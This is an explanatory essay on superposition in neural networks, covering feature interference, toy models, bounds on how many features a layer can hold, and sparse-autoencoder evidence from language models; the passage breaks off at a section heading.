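# Do superposed features stay dormant until activated? Interference between features in neural networks

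## What does it mean to say that a stored concept lies dormant?

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving those properties overlapping directions. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal numbers. Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks and offered a theory of when it should occur.

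People often come away with a simplified version of the superposition hypothesis, in which each stored concept lies dormant, without interfering with the others, until a matching input activates it. Part of this is true almost by definition, and part is an empirical claim that could be wrong. Telling them apart requires a few technical concepts.

### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. One can treat this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, that space has 4,096 dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the central vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The layers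 also contain non-linear functions that act as thresholds. The simplest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", that a network represents internally. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues weighed three and worked, without much attachment, with the idea of a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The usual assumption about format, which goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own fixed direction in activation space and that the network records the feature by adding some multiple of that direction. With d features, directions w₁ to w_d, and strengths f₁ to f_d on a given input, the activation vector h is

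h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A feature is active on an input if its strength on that input is above zero, and inactive otherwise. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about the tall, symmetric, pyramid-shaped peak of the Matterhorn. The model combines the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and perhaps the mountain itself in one vector. Beckmann and Queloz add that a feature's strength may measure the degree of a gradable property such as loudness, but for a particular bridge or person it is closer to how much evidence the input gives that the bridge or person is relevant.

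This additive model is an idealisation, though most of the theory of superposition rests on it. Real activation vectors match such a sum only approximately, and some researchers have found days of the week and months arranged in a circle, which a single direction does not capture well.

### Why some directions have to overlap

A space of m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than dimensions, at least two feature directions must overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero. (For directions of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them.) This overlap depends only on the directions, so it exists whether or not either feature is active.

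*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the classical lower bound on how much the directions must overlap. The inner products of all d directions with one another form a square matrix with d ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d. Because the directions lie in only m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and that sum is at least d²/m, its value when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves squared overlaps that total at least d(d − m)/m. Averaging this total over the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries shows that some pair overlaps by at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))).

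Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that, at its output, Llama 3 8B uses a 4,096-dimensional vector to score more than 128,000 vocabulary entries, each along its own direction. With those numbers, the bound on overlap is about 0.015, an angle of roughly 89 degrees. Some directions must therefore overlap, but no single pair has to overlap by much.

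The number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, though popular accounts sometimes overstate how many fit. Beckmann and Queloz repeat an estimate that 100 dimensions easily hold 100,000 directions at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to each other. The bound rules this out, because with that many directions in 100 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about 0.1, which puts the angle between them at or below about 84 degrees, or at or above about 96. Keeping every angle between 88 and 92 degrees would require at least about 800 dimensions.

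### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

In this literature, a neuron is a single entry of an activation vector, usually in a layer where a function such as ReLU acts on each entry separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemanticity, but the two are easily confused.

A case with two neurons and two features, used by Shi and colleagues, shows that neurons can be polysemantic even when the feature directions don't overlap. Let feature A point along the first neuron, (1, 0), and feature B along the second, (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees, so that A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and B becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Each feature now changes the activity of both neurons, and a researcher who looked at the neurons one at a time would call both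 polysemantic. But the inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so measuring along the rotated directions recovers both feature strengths exactly.

The distinction matters most in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate a residual stream vector, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have an identical model with entirely different entries. We therefore can't tell whether features overlap there from what individual entries respond to. Overlap is also not enough for superposition as Shi and colleagues define it. They also require that some decoder recover each feature's strength to within a stated tolerance, and without that condition any set of overlapping directions would qualify.

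### The argument behind the simple picture

Because the directions are only nearly perpendicular, one active feature makes several others appear slightly active to anything that reads the vector. Elhage and colleagues argued that a network can tolerate this for two reasons. First, most features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small share of inputs, so few are active at the same time and interfere with one another. Second, non-linear functions can filter out small amounts of noise. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that a text about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to need the features for quantum physics, so those two groups of features can share space with little interference.

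Stored concepts can fairly be described as dormant until their own cues activate them in the ideal case, where exactly one feature is active and the filter removes every trace of it from the readings of the others. The rest of the stored features then have no effect. However, the word "dormant" is ambiguous, because it can refer to the activations, to the readings that later layers take, or to the weights.

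In the activations, an inactive feature has strength zero, so its term in the sum is zero and it adds nothing to h. There is no faint activity for the right input to amplify.

The weights, the numbers that training fixed, last from one input to the next. Some of them write the feature by computing from earlier activations whether the property is present and, if it is, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the stream. Others read the feature by taking an inner product with the stream and using the result. According to Beckmann and Queloz, activations reveal that a model has a feature, while the feature itself is encoded in weights and biases (constants that shift a neuron's threshold) that dispose parts of the model to respond to certain inputs. In much the same sense, a sugar lump in a dry bowl is soluble even though none of it is dissolving.

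Within a single text, a feature active on the first line can affect the tenth, because attention layers copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones. Only the weights persist from one text to the next. So "stored" means that the weights can write and read a direction, and "dormant", applied to activations, means only that the network is not currently writing it.

### Inactive does not mean read as zero

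The weights that read a feature have no off switch. They take their inner product on every input, whether or not their own feature is active. Suppose that all directions have length one and that the network reads feature i along its own direction. The readout, rᵢ, is then

rᵢ = wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), with the sum running over every j other than i

The term fᵢ is the signal. The sum is the interference, which adds up the strengths of all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature i. Setting fᵢ to zero removes the signal but leaves the interference unchanged. Because of overlap, feature i can be inactive (fᵢ = 0) while its readout rᵢ is nonzero, or active while rᵢ is zero.

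For example, small networks can learn to represent five features in a plane, with their directions spaced evenly like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31; the other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, its own readout is 1, and the readouts of the four inactive features are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero but leaves the two 0.31s unchanged. If a later layer treats 0.31 as a sign that the property is present, the result is a false activation, a readout that indicates an inactive feature is present.

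A feature can also be active while its readout is zero. If all five features are equally active, their arrows cancel, so h and every readout are zero. Shi and colleagues analyze the same cancellation with three directions 120 degrees apart, where no decoder can distinguish "all active" from "none active" because both produce the same vector.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one of two features is present and the network must avoid reporting the other, from simultaneous interference, where both are present and the network must report each at its proper strength. Sparsity helps far more with the simultaneous kind. If two unrelated features are each active on 1 input in 100, then out of 10,000 inputs, both are active on about 1 and exactly one is active on about 198. Halving how often each feature occurs cuts the joint cases to a quarter but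 the single cases only to about half. The situation most relevant to dormancy, an inactive feature beside an active one, is therefore much more common than the joint case. Sparsity alone does not prevent interference there, so the network also has to filter it out.

Training may also produce a readout direction that differs from the feature's own and avoids overlap with some neighbouring features. This can lower the error, but when there are more features than dimensions, no set of readout directions can avoid all overlap for every feature.

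Each overlap in a wide layer may be tiny, but their combined effect depends on their signs. If a hundred active features of strength 1 each overlap the same inactive feature by 0.015, with random signs, the inactive feature's readout typically moves by about 0.15, which a threshold could filter out. If all the signs are the same, the readout moves by 1.5, more than the feature itself would produce if it were active at strength 1.

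### Four claims in one picture

The simple picture bundles together four claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Most features are inactive on most inputs. A count over ordinary text would refute this if it found a large share of a layer's features active on a typical token.
2. Inactive features are not read as present. It would be enough to find ordinary inputs on which a feature has strength zero and later layers nevertheless act on its readout as though it were there.
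3. Only a matching input sets a feature off. The counterexample would be an input, possibly one built for the purpose, that lacks the property and still drives the network's behaviour through that feature.
4. Training on one subject leaves unused features alone. Train a model further on text where some feature stays inactive, and the claim fails if the feature's direction, readout or effect on the output has changed.

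The sparsity argument supports these claims to very different degrees. Elhage and colleagues built the first claim into their experiments by generating synthetic inputs in which each feature was usually zero. Their filtering mechanism addresses the claim about readouts. The argument gives much less support to the claim that only a matching input can activate a stored concept, because it concerns the inputs a network normally receives. Stevinson and colleagues accept that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but observe that an attacker can construct inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produces. In that case, the hundred small terms all share a sign. The argument doesn't cover further training, because it describes the activations of a network with fixed weights.

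### How well established is superposition itself?

All of this assumes that large models use superposition, and the evidence for that is mainly indirect. In a toy network, researchers supply the features, so they can inspect and count every direction. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." In a language model, researchers can read the vocabulary directions at the output layer from the weights. But nobody has a list of the features in the intermediate layers, so researchers have to estimate them from the model's activations.

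The chief tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that researchers train on activation vectors collected from one place in the model. It converts each vector h into a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, and then approximates h as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with one direction per coefficient. The training objective penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many coefficients at once. SAEs suit superposition because the dictionary has far more entries than h has dimensions, whereas older methods such as principal component analysis return at most one direction per dimension. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it is only a candidate feature of the model until separate proof shows that the model has that feature.

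Researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz describe one latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced that latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge. This technique, called steering, adds to a chosen direction while the model runs. The result is good evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior.

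It is weaker evidence that features outnumber dimensions. Researchers choose a dictionary's size before training, so 34 million latents do not show that the model has 34 million features. Steering along one direction would work just as well if all the model's features were perpendicular. Shi and colleagues in effect concede this when they say that a successful intervention does not establish the number of features. Their survey also reports that SAEs with dictionary directions frozen at random values matched trained ones on three standard scores, which should lower confidence in those scores.

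Evidence from single neurons has a similar limit. Using probes, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found neurons in the early layers of the Pythia language models that respond both to a particular compound word and to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, adding three such neurons together identified it almost perfectly. One would expect this pattern from shared directions, but the experiments did not try to show that features outnumbered neurons. There is also contrary evidence from outside language. In one transformer built to forecast time series, widening the dictionary barely changed performance, and the author concluded that the model did not need superposition.

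Beckmann and Queloz describe superposition as an early theory that may yet be disproven but is useful for now as a working hypothesis. That seems about right for the middle layers of large models. A direct test would start from an agreed list of features for one layer, fix a type of decoder and a tolerance for error, and check whether the decoder recovers more features than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues include compiling such a list among the work still to be done.

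## How can overlapping features be kept apart?

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so most of the evidence on how to keep features apart comes from toy networks and theorems, in which the features are given. In both, the number of features active together and the kind of calculation used to read them matter more than the exact angles between feature directions.

### A network that compresses and rebuilds

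The standard toy network comes from Elhage and colleagues. Its input is a list f of d feature strengths. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector, h = Wf, with only m entries. The columns of W are the feature directions, so h is the same weighted sum as in the previous section. The network's task is to rebuild the list from h, using the formula

f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) gives all d readouts, each the inner product of h with one feature direction. The bias b then shifts each readout by a constant, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts only W and b.

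Elhage and colleagues trained the network on random inputs. In each input, every feature had a fixed probability of being zero and otherwise took a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error of the rebuilt list, with each feature's error weighted by a preset importance. Storing an extra feature lowers the error on that feature, but it also adds interference to the readouts of others once the layer holds more features than dimensions. Training balances this gain against the interference.

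One experiment trained a network to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was active on every input, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and did not represent the other fifteen. A linear version, without the ReLU, does the same at any level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network represented more than five features once they were sparse enough. The less important features shared directions first, and the most important ones each kept their own dimension until all the features were very sparse.

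At first, features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, in which one feature's direction is the negative of the other's. Sparser features produced more crowded arrangements. To compare these arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. For directions of length one, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. A feature that overlaps no other scores 1. In an opposite pair, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In an equilateral triangle, where the overlaps are −1/2, each scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The trained features clustered at these values and a few others, including 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/4 for a tetrahedron.

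The shapes tended to lie in perpendicular parts of the space, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own shape. For example, a layer with 30 dimensions has room for 15 perpendicular planes. With a pentagon of features in each plane, the layer would store 75 features, and each would overlap with only four others.

Much of this geometry may not carry over to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues thought some of it was probably specific to their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a different loss tends to form one large block of overlapping directions, while the ReLU network forms small shapes. Neel Nanda guesses in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that opposite pairs are the arrangement most likely to appear in real models. The toy network only stores features and reads them back, but real layers also have to compute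 new features from overlapping ones.

A feature can also be too rare for the network to store. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5 percent of inputs, and changed how often one of them occurred. When it became more common, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, until at some point the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs. The network then had no direction for the fifth feature, so it would be wrong to call that feature dormant.

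### Two features in one dimension

The opposite pair is simple enough to work out by hand. Shi and colleagues do so for two features that are each either off (0) or on (1). Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and the layer has a single dimension. Feature 1 points in the positive direction and feature 2 in the negative, so

h = f₁ − f₂

The readout for feature 1 is ReLU(h), and the readout for feature 2 is ReLU(−h). With p = 0.05, the four possible inputs give these results:

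| Active features | Share of inputs | h | Readouts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 1 | 4.75% | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Only feature 2 | 4.75% | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

The readouts are wrong only when both features are active and cancel out. That happens with probability p² and produces a squared error of 2, so the expected error is 2p², or 0.005. If the network instead stored only feature 1 and always output 0 for feature 2, it would be wrong whenever feature 2 was active, for an expected error of p, or 0.05. Sharing the dimension therefore reduces the expected error by a factor of ten.

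The comparison slightly favors sharing because it assumes that a network storing only feature 1 outputs 0 for feature 2. Outputting feature 2's average strength instead would reduce that network's error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475. Sharing would then have the lower error only when p is below 1/3, rather than 1/2, but the difference hardly matters for sparse features.

Without the ReLU, the advantage disappears. The best linear estimate of f₁ is h/2 plus a constant, which explains half of the variance in f₁ (R² = 1/2). Making the features rarer does not raise R², because f₁ and f₂ contribute equally to the variance of h at every value of p. The total error over both features is p(1 − p), the same as if the network stored one feature and guessed the average for the other. With the ReLU, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

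This matters to researchers who search for features by fitting linear probes, or linear readouts, to a model's activations. In the opposite pair, a linear probe would explain only half of the variance of a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly. A low probe score therefore need not mean that the feature is absent, as Shi and colleagues point out.

### Why sparsity alone is not enough

A single active feature disturbs the readouts of inactive ones, as the previous section explained. The fact that sparse features rarely occur together therefore doesn't mean that they rarely interfere, though people often explain superposition that way.

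In the opposite pair with p = 0.05, exactly one feature is active on 9.5 percent of inputs. On those inputs, the inactive feature's inner product with h is −1, an error as large as the feature itself. If the network used these inner products without a ReLU, the expected error would be 2p, or 0.1, twice the error of storing one feature and dropping the other. Making the features sparser would not change this ratio.

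The ReLU changes this comparison by removing the errors that occur when only one feature is active, whose rate is proportional to p. The remaining errors occur only when both features are active, at a rate of p². The advantage of sharing the dimension therefore grows much faster as features become sparser. At p = 0.005, sharing is a hundred times better than storing one feature alone.

Nanda named these two cases alternating and simultaneous interference. In *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems, Nanda observes that the toy networks mostly learn to deal with the alternating kind but "just break with simultaneous interference", and that the simultaneous kind doesn't matter when p is small.

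Two sparse features are rarely active together, but a layer with many sparse features can still have many active at once. Suppose a million features are each active, independently, on 1 input in 10,000. A given pair is active together on only 1 input in 100 million, yet the average input has 100 active features. Elhage and colleagues focus on inputs with a single active feature because, at the extreme sparsity they analyze, such inputs account for nearly all the error. This requires the expected number of active features per input to be well below one. Arranging features in small, mutually perpendicular groups relaxes the requirement somewhat, because only features in the same group interfere.

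### Three features and the cost of a bias

Three features can share a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair of directions has an inner product of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, at strength t, the activation vector's inner products with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0, leaving t, 0 and 0, which are the features' actual strengths for any t.

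Errors are larger when features are active together. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's readout by half a unit, so both are read at half strength, while the third is correctly read as absent. If all three are equally active, they cancel and look the same as if none were active, as noted in the previous section, and the error grows without limit as their common strength rises.

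These failures are rare enough for the triangle to be worthwhile. If features are either off or on, the triangle's expected error is 1.5p²(1 + p), or about 0.004 at p = 0.05. Putting two features in an opposite pair and giving the third its own dimension would give an error of 0.005. Elhage and colleagues also describe the equilateral triangle as the best strategy for three equally important and sparse features in a plane.

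Opposite pairs and triangles have only negative overlaps, so when one feature is active, a ReLU removes the interference without changing that feature's readout. A pentagon also has positive overlaps, so the 0.31 readouts of an active feature's two neighbours pass through the ReLU. A negative bias can remove these by subtracting 0.31 from every readout before the ReLU, which reduces the neighbours to zero.

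The true signal drops as well, from 1 to 0.69. A network can compensate with longer weight vectors, which magnify every readout. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks did this, combining longer weights with a slight negative bias. But the magnification restores only signals near full strength. When the bias removes the neighbours' readouts completely and the weights are long enough for strength 1 to read as 1, a feature at strength 0.5 reads as about 0.28. A feature at strength 0.3 reads as zero. A larger bias prevents more false activations but also hides more weakly active features.

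### A layer of realistic width

The same trade-off appears on a larger scale in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3 8B's residual stream. Suppose this layer stores a million features in random, independent directions, and the network reads each feature along its own direction. On a given input, 100 features are active, all at strength 1. A trained model will not match these assumptions exactly, but they make the interference easy to calculate.

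The overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, when m = 4,096. The readout of an inactive feature is the sum of 100 such overlaps. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. Its distribution is close to a bell curve. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves a bound of this type and tests the bell-curve approximation in simulations with up to 512 dimensions and 24 active features. The approximation came close to the true failure rate when failures were rare.

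Each feature in this example is active on only 1 input in 10,000 on average, which is very sparse. Yet practically every one of the million readouts is slightly wrong on every input. A threshold can remove most of these errors, so what matters is how many readouts land on the wrong side of it:

| Active features | Threshold | False activations per input | Active features missed per input |
|---|---|---|---|
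| 100 | 0.5 | about 690 | about 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.7 | about 4 | about 3 |
| 100 | 0.8 | about 0.15 | about 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 |

A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Only about 1 in 1,500 inactive features exceeds it, but with nearly a million inactive features, there are still about seven false activations for every active feature. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes almost all of these false activations but also misses about a tenth of the active features, because interference lowers a readout as often as it raises it. A threshold of about 0.7 is close to the best compromise, and it still leaves several errors on a typical input.

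With 20 active features, the standard deviation falls to 0.07, so a threshold of 0.5 is seven standard deviations from zero and there are almost no false activations. Reducing the number of active features by a factor of five has reduced the number of false activations by a factor of more than a billion. Whether inactive features stay below the threshold in a real layer therefore depends heavily on how many features are active at once, and a modest error in estimating that number could reverse the answer.

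When active features differ in strength, the interference depends on more than how many there are. In general, its variance is the sum of the squared strengths of the active features, divided by m. One feature at strength 10 therefore contributes as much as a hundred features at strength 1, and can hide weak features that would otherwise be easy to read. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba, and found that a few latents were much stronger than the rest. If the strengths of the model's own features are similarly uneven, counting the active ones will not be enough to predict the interference.

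### Whether better directions would help

Training can barely reduce the average overlap below that of random directions. The limit on overlap from the previous section, known as the Welch bound, applies to the root-mean-square overlap across all pairs as well as to the worst pair. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.01559. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.01563, only about 0.2 percent higher. Training can still influence which features overlap and with which sign, which may matter a lot if some features tend to occur together. But if every set of active features is equally likely, rearranging the directions can barely reduce the noise.

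A network can also read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of features for "cat" and "happy" whose directions overlap. If each feature's readout direction is perpendicular to the other's feature direction, the network recovers both features perfectly. Overlapping features need not interfere, because interference depends on the angle between one feature's readout direction and another feature's direction.

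This works for two features in two dimensions, but a crowded layer has more features than perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues show that, when d features vary independently and equally and their directions are spread as evenly as possible across m dimensions, the best linear readout reduces the squared error by a factor of d/m. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that factor is about 244. However, this readout is just the ordinary one multiplied by m/d. It shrinks the true signal by the same proportion as the interference, so a threshold separates the two no better than before.

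### How wide a layer has to be

Several theorems state how many dimensions a layer needs for a given number of features. Their answers differ enormously because they guarantee different things.

Garg and colleagues required each feature to have one fixed linear readout that comes within a tolerance ε of the feature's true strength. This must hold for all d features at once, on every input with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order k² log d is enough, and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary, provided ε is fixed and d is large compared with k. For a fixed k, the number of features can thus grow exponentially with the width, which supports the idea of superposition. But the required width grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

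The square comes from a worst-case argument. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can't shift any readout by more than ε, even if all their effects have the same sign. Random directions meet this condition if the layer is wide enough. Their overlaps shrink with the square root of the width, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.11, so with ε = 0.5 the argument covers only four active features. It would cover only 32 even if every overlap were as small as the Welch bound allows.

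Garg and colleagues prove that no design can do much better. In a layer that is too narrow, some feature's readout must respond to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of the features with same-sign responses shifts the readout by more than ε. The proof covers every choice of feature and readout directions. It doesn't establish whether such an input would ever occur naturally, though someone might construct one on purpose.

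Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout does not remove this limit. For features that are either off or on, Garg and colleagues prove that the necessary width is of the same order even if each readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The ReLU did help with the opposite pair, but only by reducing the average error over inputs in which the two features were rarely active together. It did not help when both were active, and a guarantee for every input has to cover that case.

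Vompa gives the corresponding result for a typical input. Fix any set of k active features, draw the feature directions at random, and ask how likely it is that every readout comes within ε of the true strength. In the notation used here, and with no source of noise other than interference, the chance of failure is at most δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

The required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k², because overlaps with random signs mostly cancel. With a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, 20 active features need about 3,100 dimensions and 100 need about 15,300. This fits the calculation for 4,096 dimensions, where 20 active features caused no trouble and 100 did. Under the weaker guarantee, any particular set of directions may still fail on some combinations of features. Trained directions also depend on the data, so they are not random in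 the way the theorem assumes.

### Reading all the features together

The methods so far read each feature separately. Sparse recovery, a family of methods from compressed sensing, instead searches for a short list of active features that together explain the whole vector h. The best-known version, basis pursuit, finds the list of strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists that produce h exactly. With suitable feature directions, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough for basis pursuit to exactly recover every list with at most k active features.

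Matching pursuit, a simpler related method, helps show why this works better. It finds the feature with the largest readout, subtracts that feature's contribution from h, and reads the remainder again. Each correct subtraction removes that feature's interference from all the other readouts. In the layer with 100 active features, correctly subtracting 50 of them would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 0.16 to 0.11, making the rest easier to find.

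The table below compares the three guarantees for a million features and a tolerance of 0.5. The first row uses the random construction in Garg and colleagues' proof, so its width is enough but may be more than necessary.

| Method and guarantee | Width for 20 active features | Width for 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, every input (Garg and colleagues) | about 88,000 | about 2.2 million |
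| Linear readout, typical input (Vompa) | about 3,100 | about 15,300 |
| Sparse recovery, every input | a constant times 220 | a constant times 920 |

With 100 active features, the construction in the first row needs more dimensions than there are features, so a network would use fewer by giving each feature its own dimension. The constant in the last row depends on the directions and the recovery method, but it doesn't grow with the number of features.

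Sparse recovery requires knowing all the feature directions. It also requires any small set of them to be close to perpendicular as a group, a condition known as restricted isometry. Random directions usually satisfy this condition in a wide enough layer, but nobody can check it for a language model whose features are unknown. Shi and colleagues note that wide angles between pairs do not guarantee it. The triangle has the widest possible angles for three directions in a plane, but it still fails when all three features are active.

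It is also unclear whether language models do anything like this. A single neuron takes one inner product and applies one non-linear function, so it can't subtract one feature before reading another. A sequence of layers could, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of iterative recovery. But the proof doesn't show that trained language models learn to do so.

The choice of method seems to matter for extracting features from a model. The usual sparse autoencoder reads each latent with one inner product and a cutoff, so it has the same limits as other separate readouts. When Vompa replaced Qwen3-4B's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by about 0.10 for a standard autoencoder and 0.04 for one based on matching pursuit. Another iterative method, which adjusts all the strengths together, was no better than the standard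 autoencoder after 4 steps and worse after 16. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's success to the few very large strengths in the language model's activations, which the method can subtract first. These tests measured only reconstruction, so they don't show whether the latents that matching pursuit found are closer to the model's own features.

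## How many features are active at once in a real language model, and how much do they overlap?

Interference in a layer depends mainly on how many features are active at once and how much their directions overlap. Most estimates for language models come from sparse autoencoders, so they measure the autoencoder's dictionary of features, which is only indirect evidence about the model.

### How many latents fire on each token

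The average number of latents active per token is called L0. Gemma Scope is a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. Its standard versions have an L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The same paper used some of Gemma Scope's transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Each transcoder had about 16,000 latents, of which 70 to 115 were active per token, depending on the layer.

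The number of active latents varies more widely across dictionaries for newer models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) deliberately uses sparse SAEs for Gemma 3 27B, with 10 to 20 latents active. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a dictionary for Qwen3-1.7B whose name specifies 32K latents and an L0 of 100.

| Model | Latents in the dictionary | Active per token | Share active |
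|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (transcoders) | about 16,000 | 70 to 115 | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16,384 | 10 to 20 | 0.06% to 0.12% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 32,000 | 100 | 0.3% |

The last column is also the share of tokens on which an average latent fires, but individual latents can fire far less often. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a small one-layer transformer. The latents typically fired on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million tokens.

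In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired in 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than 1 in a million. Almost none of the ultra-rare latents had a recognizable meaning. The researchers concluded that these were probably a by-product of training the autoencoder, which would mean they aren't dormant concepts.

At face value, these figures support the simple picture's first claim, that most features are inactive on most inputs. On a typical token, more than 99 percent of the features in each dictionary are inactive.

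### Why low counts are weak evidence of sparsity

Researchers largely choose these numbers. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each token and sets the rest to zero, so its L0 is k no matter what the model represents. Other designs penalize activity during training, and a stronger penalty gives a lower L0. Researchers also choose the dictionary size, and doubling it while keeping k fixed halves the share of active latents without any change in the model.

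An SAE can find sparse latents even in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their transformer, then trained an SAE on the shuffled network. Many of the SAE's latents each responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". These latents are inactive on nearly all text, but their sparsity comes from the text and the way the SAE is trained.

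The wrong L0 can also change what the latents represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on synthetic data in which 11 features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. One with an L0 of 18 mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. One with an L0 of 5 merged features that tended to occur together, which affected every latent. Nobody knows how many features are active on average in a language model, so it is unclear whether an L0 of 15 or 100 is too low or too high.

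Counting properties in the text itself gives better evidence for the first claim, because it doesn't depend on an autoencoder. In the training data that Bricken and colleagues used, only 0.13 percent of tokens were in Arabic script, so a feature that tracked Arabic script accurately would be inactive on 99.87 percent of tokens. The same reasoning applies to most specific subjects, people and places, but not to properties that every text has, such as how far a token is into its sentence.

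The first claim also has a wide margin for error. If a layer had 16,384 features and an SAE with an L0 of 100 missed nine out of ten active ones, 1,000 features would be active and 94 percent would still be inactive.

Interference has no such margin, because it depends on the number of active features relative to the layer's width. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). With random directions and equal strengths, the noise in a readout would be about 0.08 of a full signal for 15 active features, 0.21 for 100 and 0.66 for 1,000. A threshold would work almost perfectly with 15 active features but would be nearly useless with 1,000. So we can be fairly confident that most features are inactive without knowing whether few enough are active for readouts to be accurate.

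### Latents that are active much of the time

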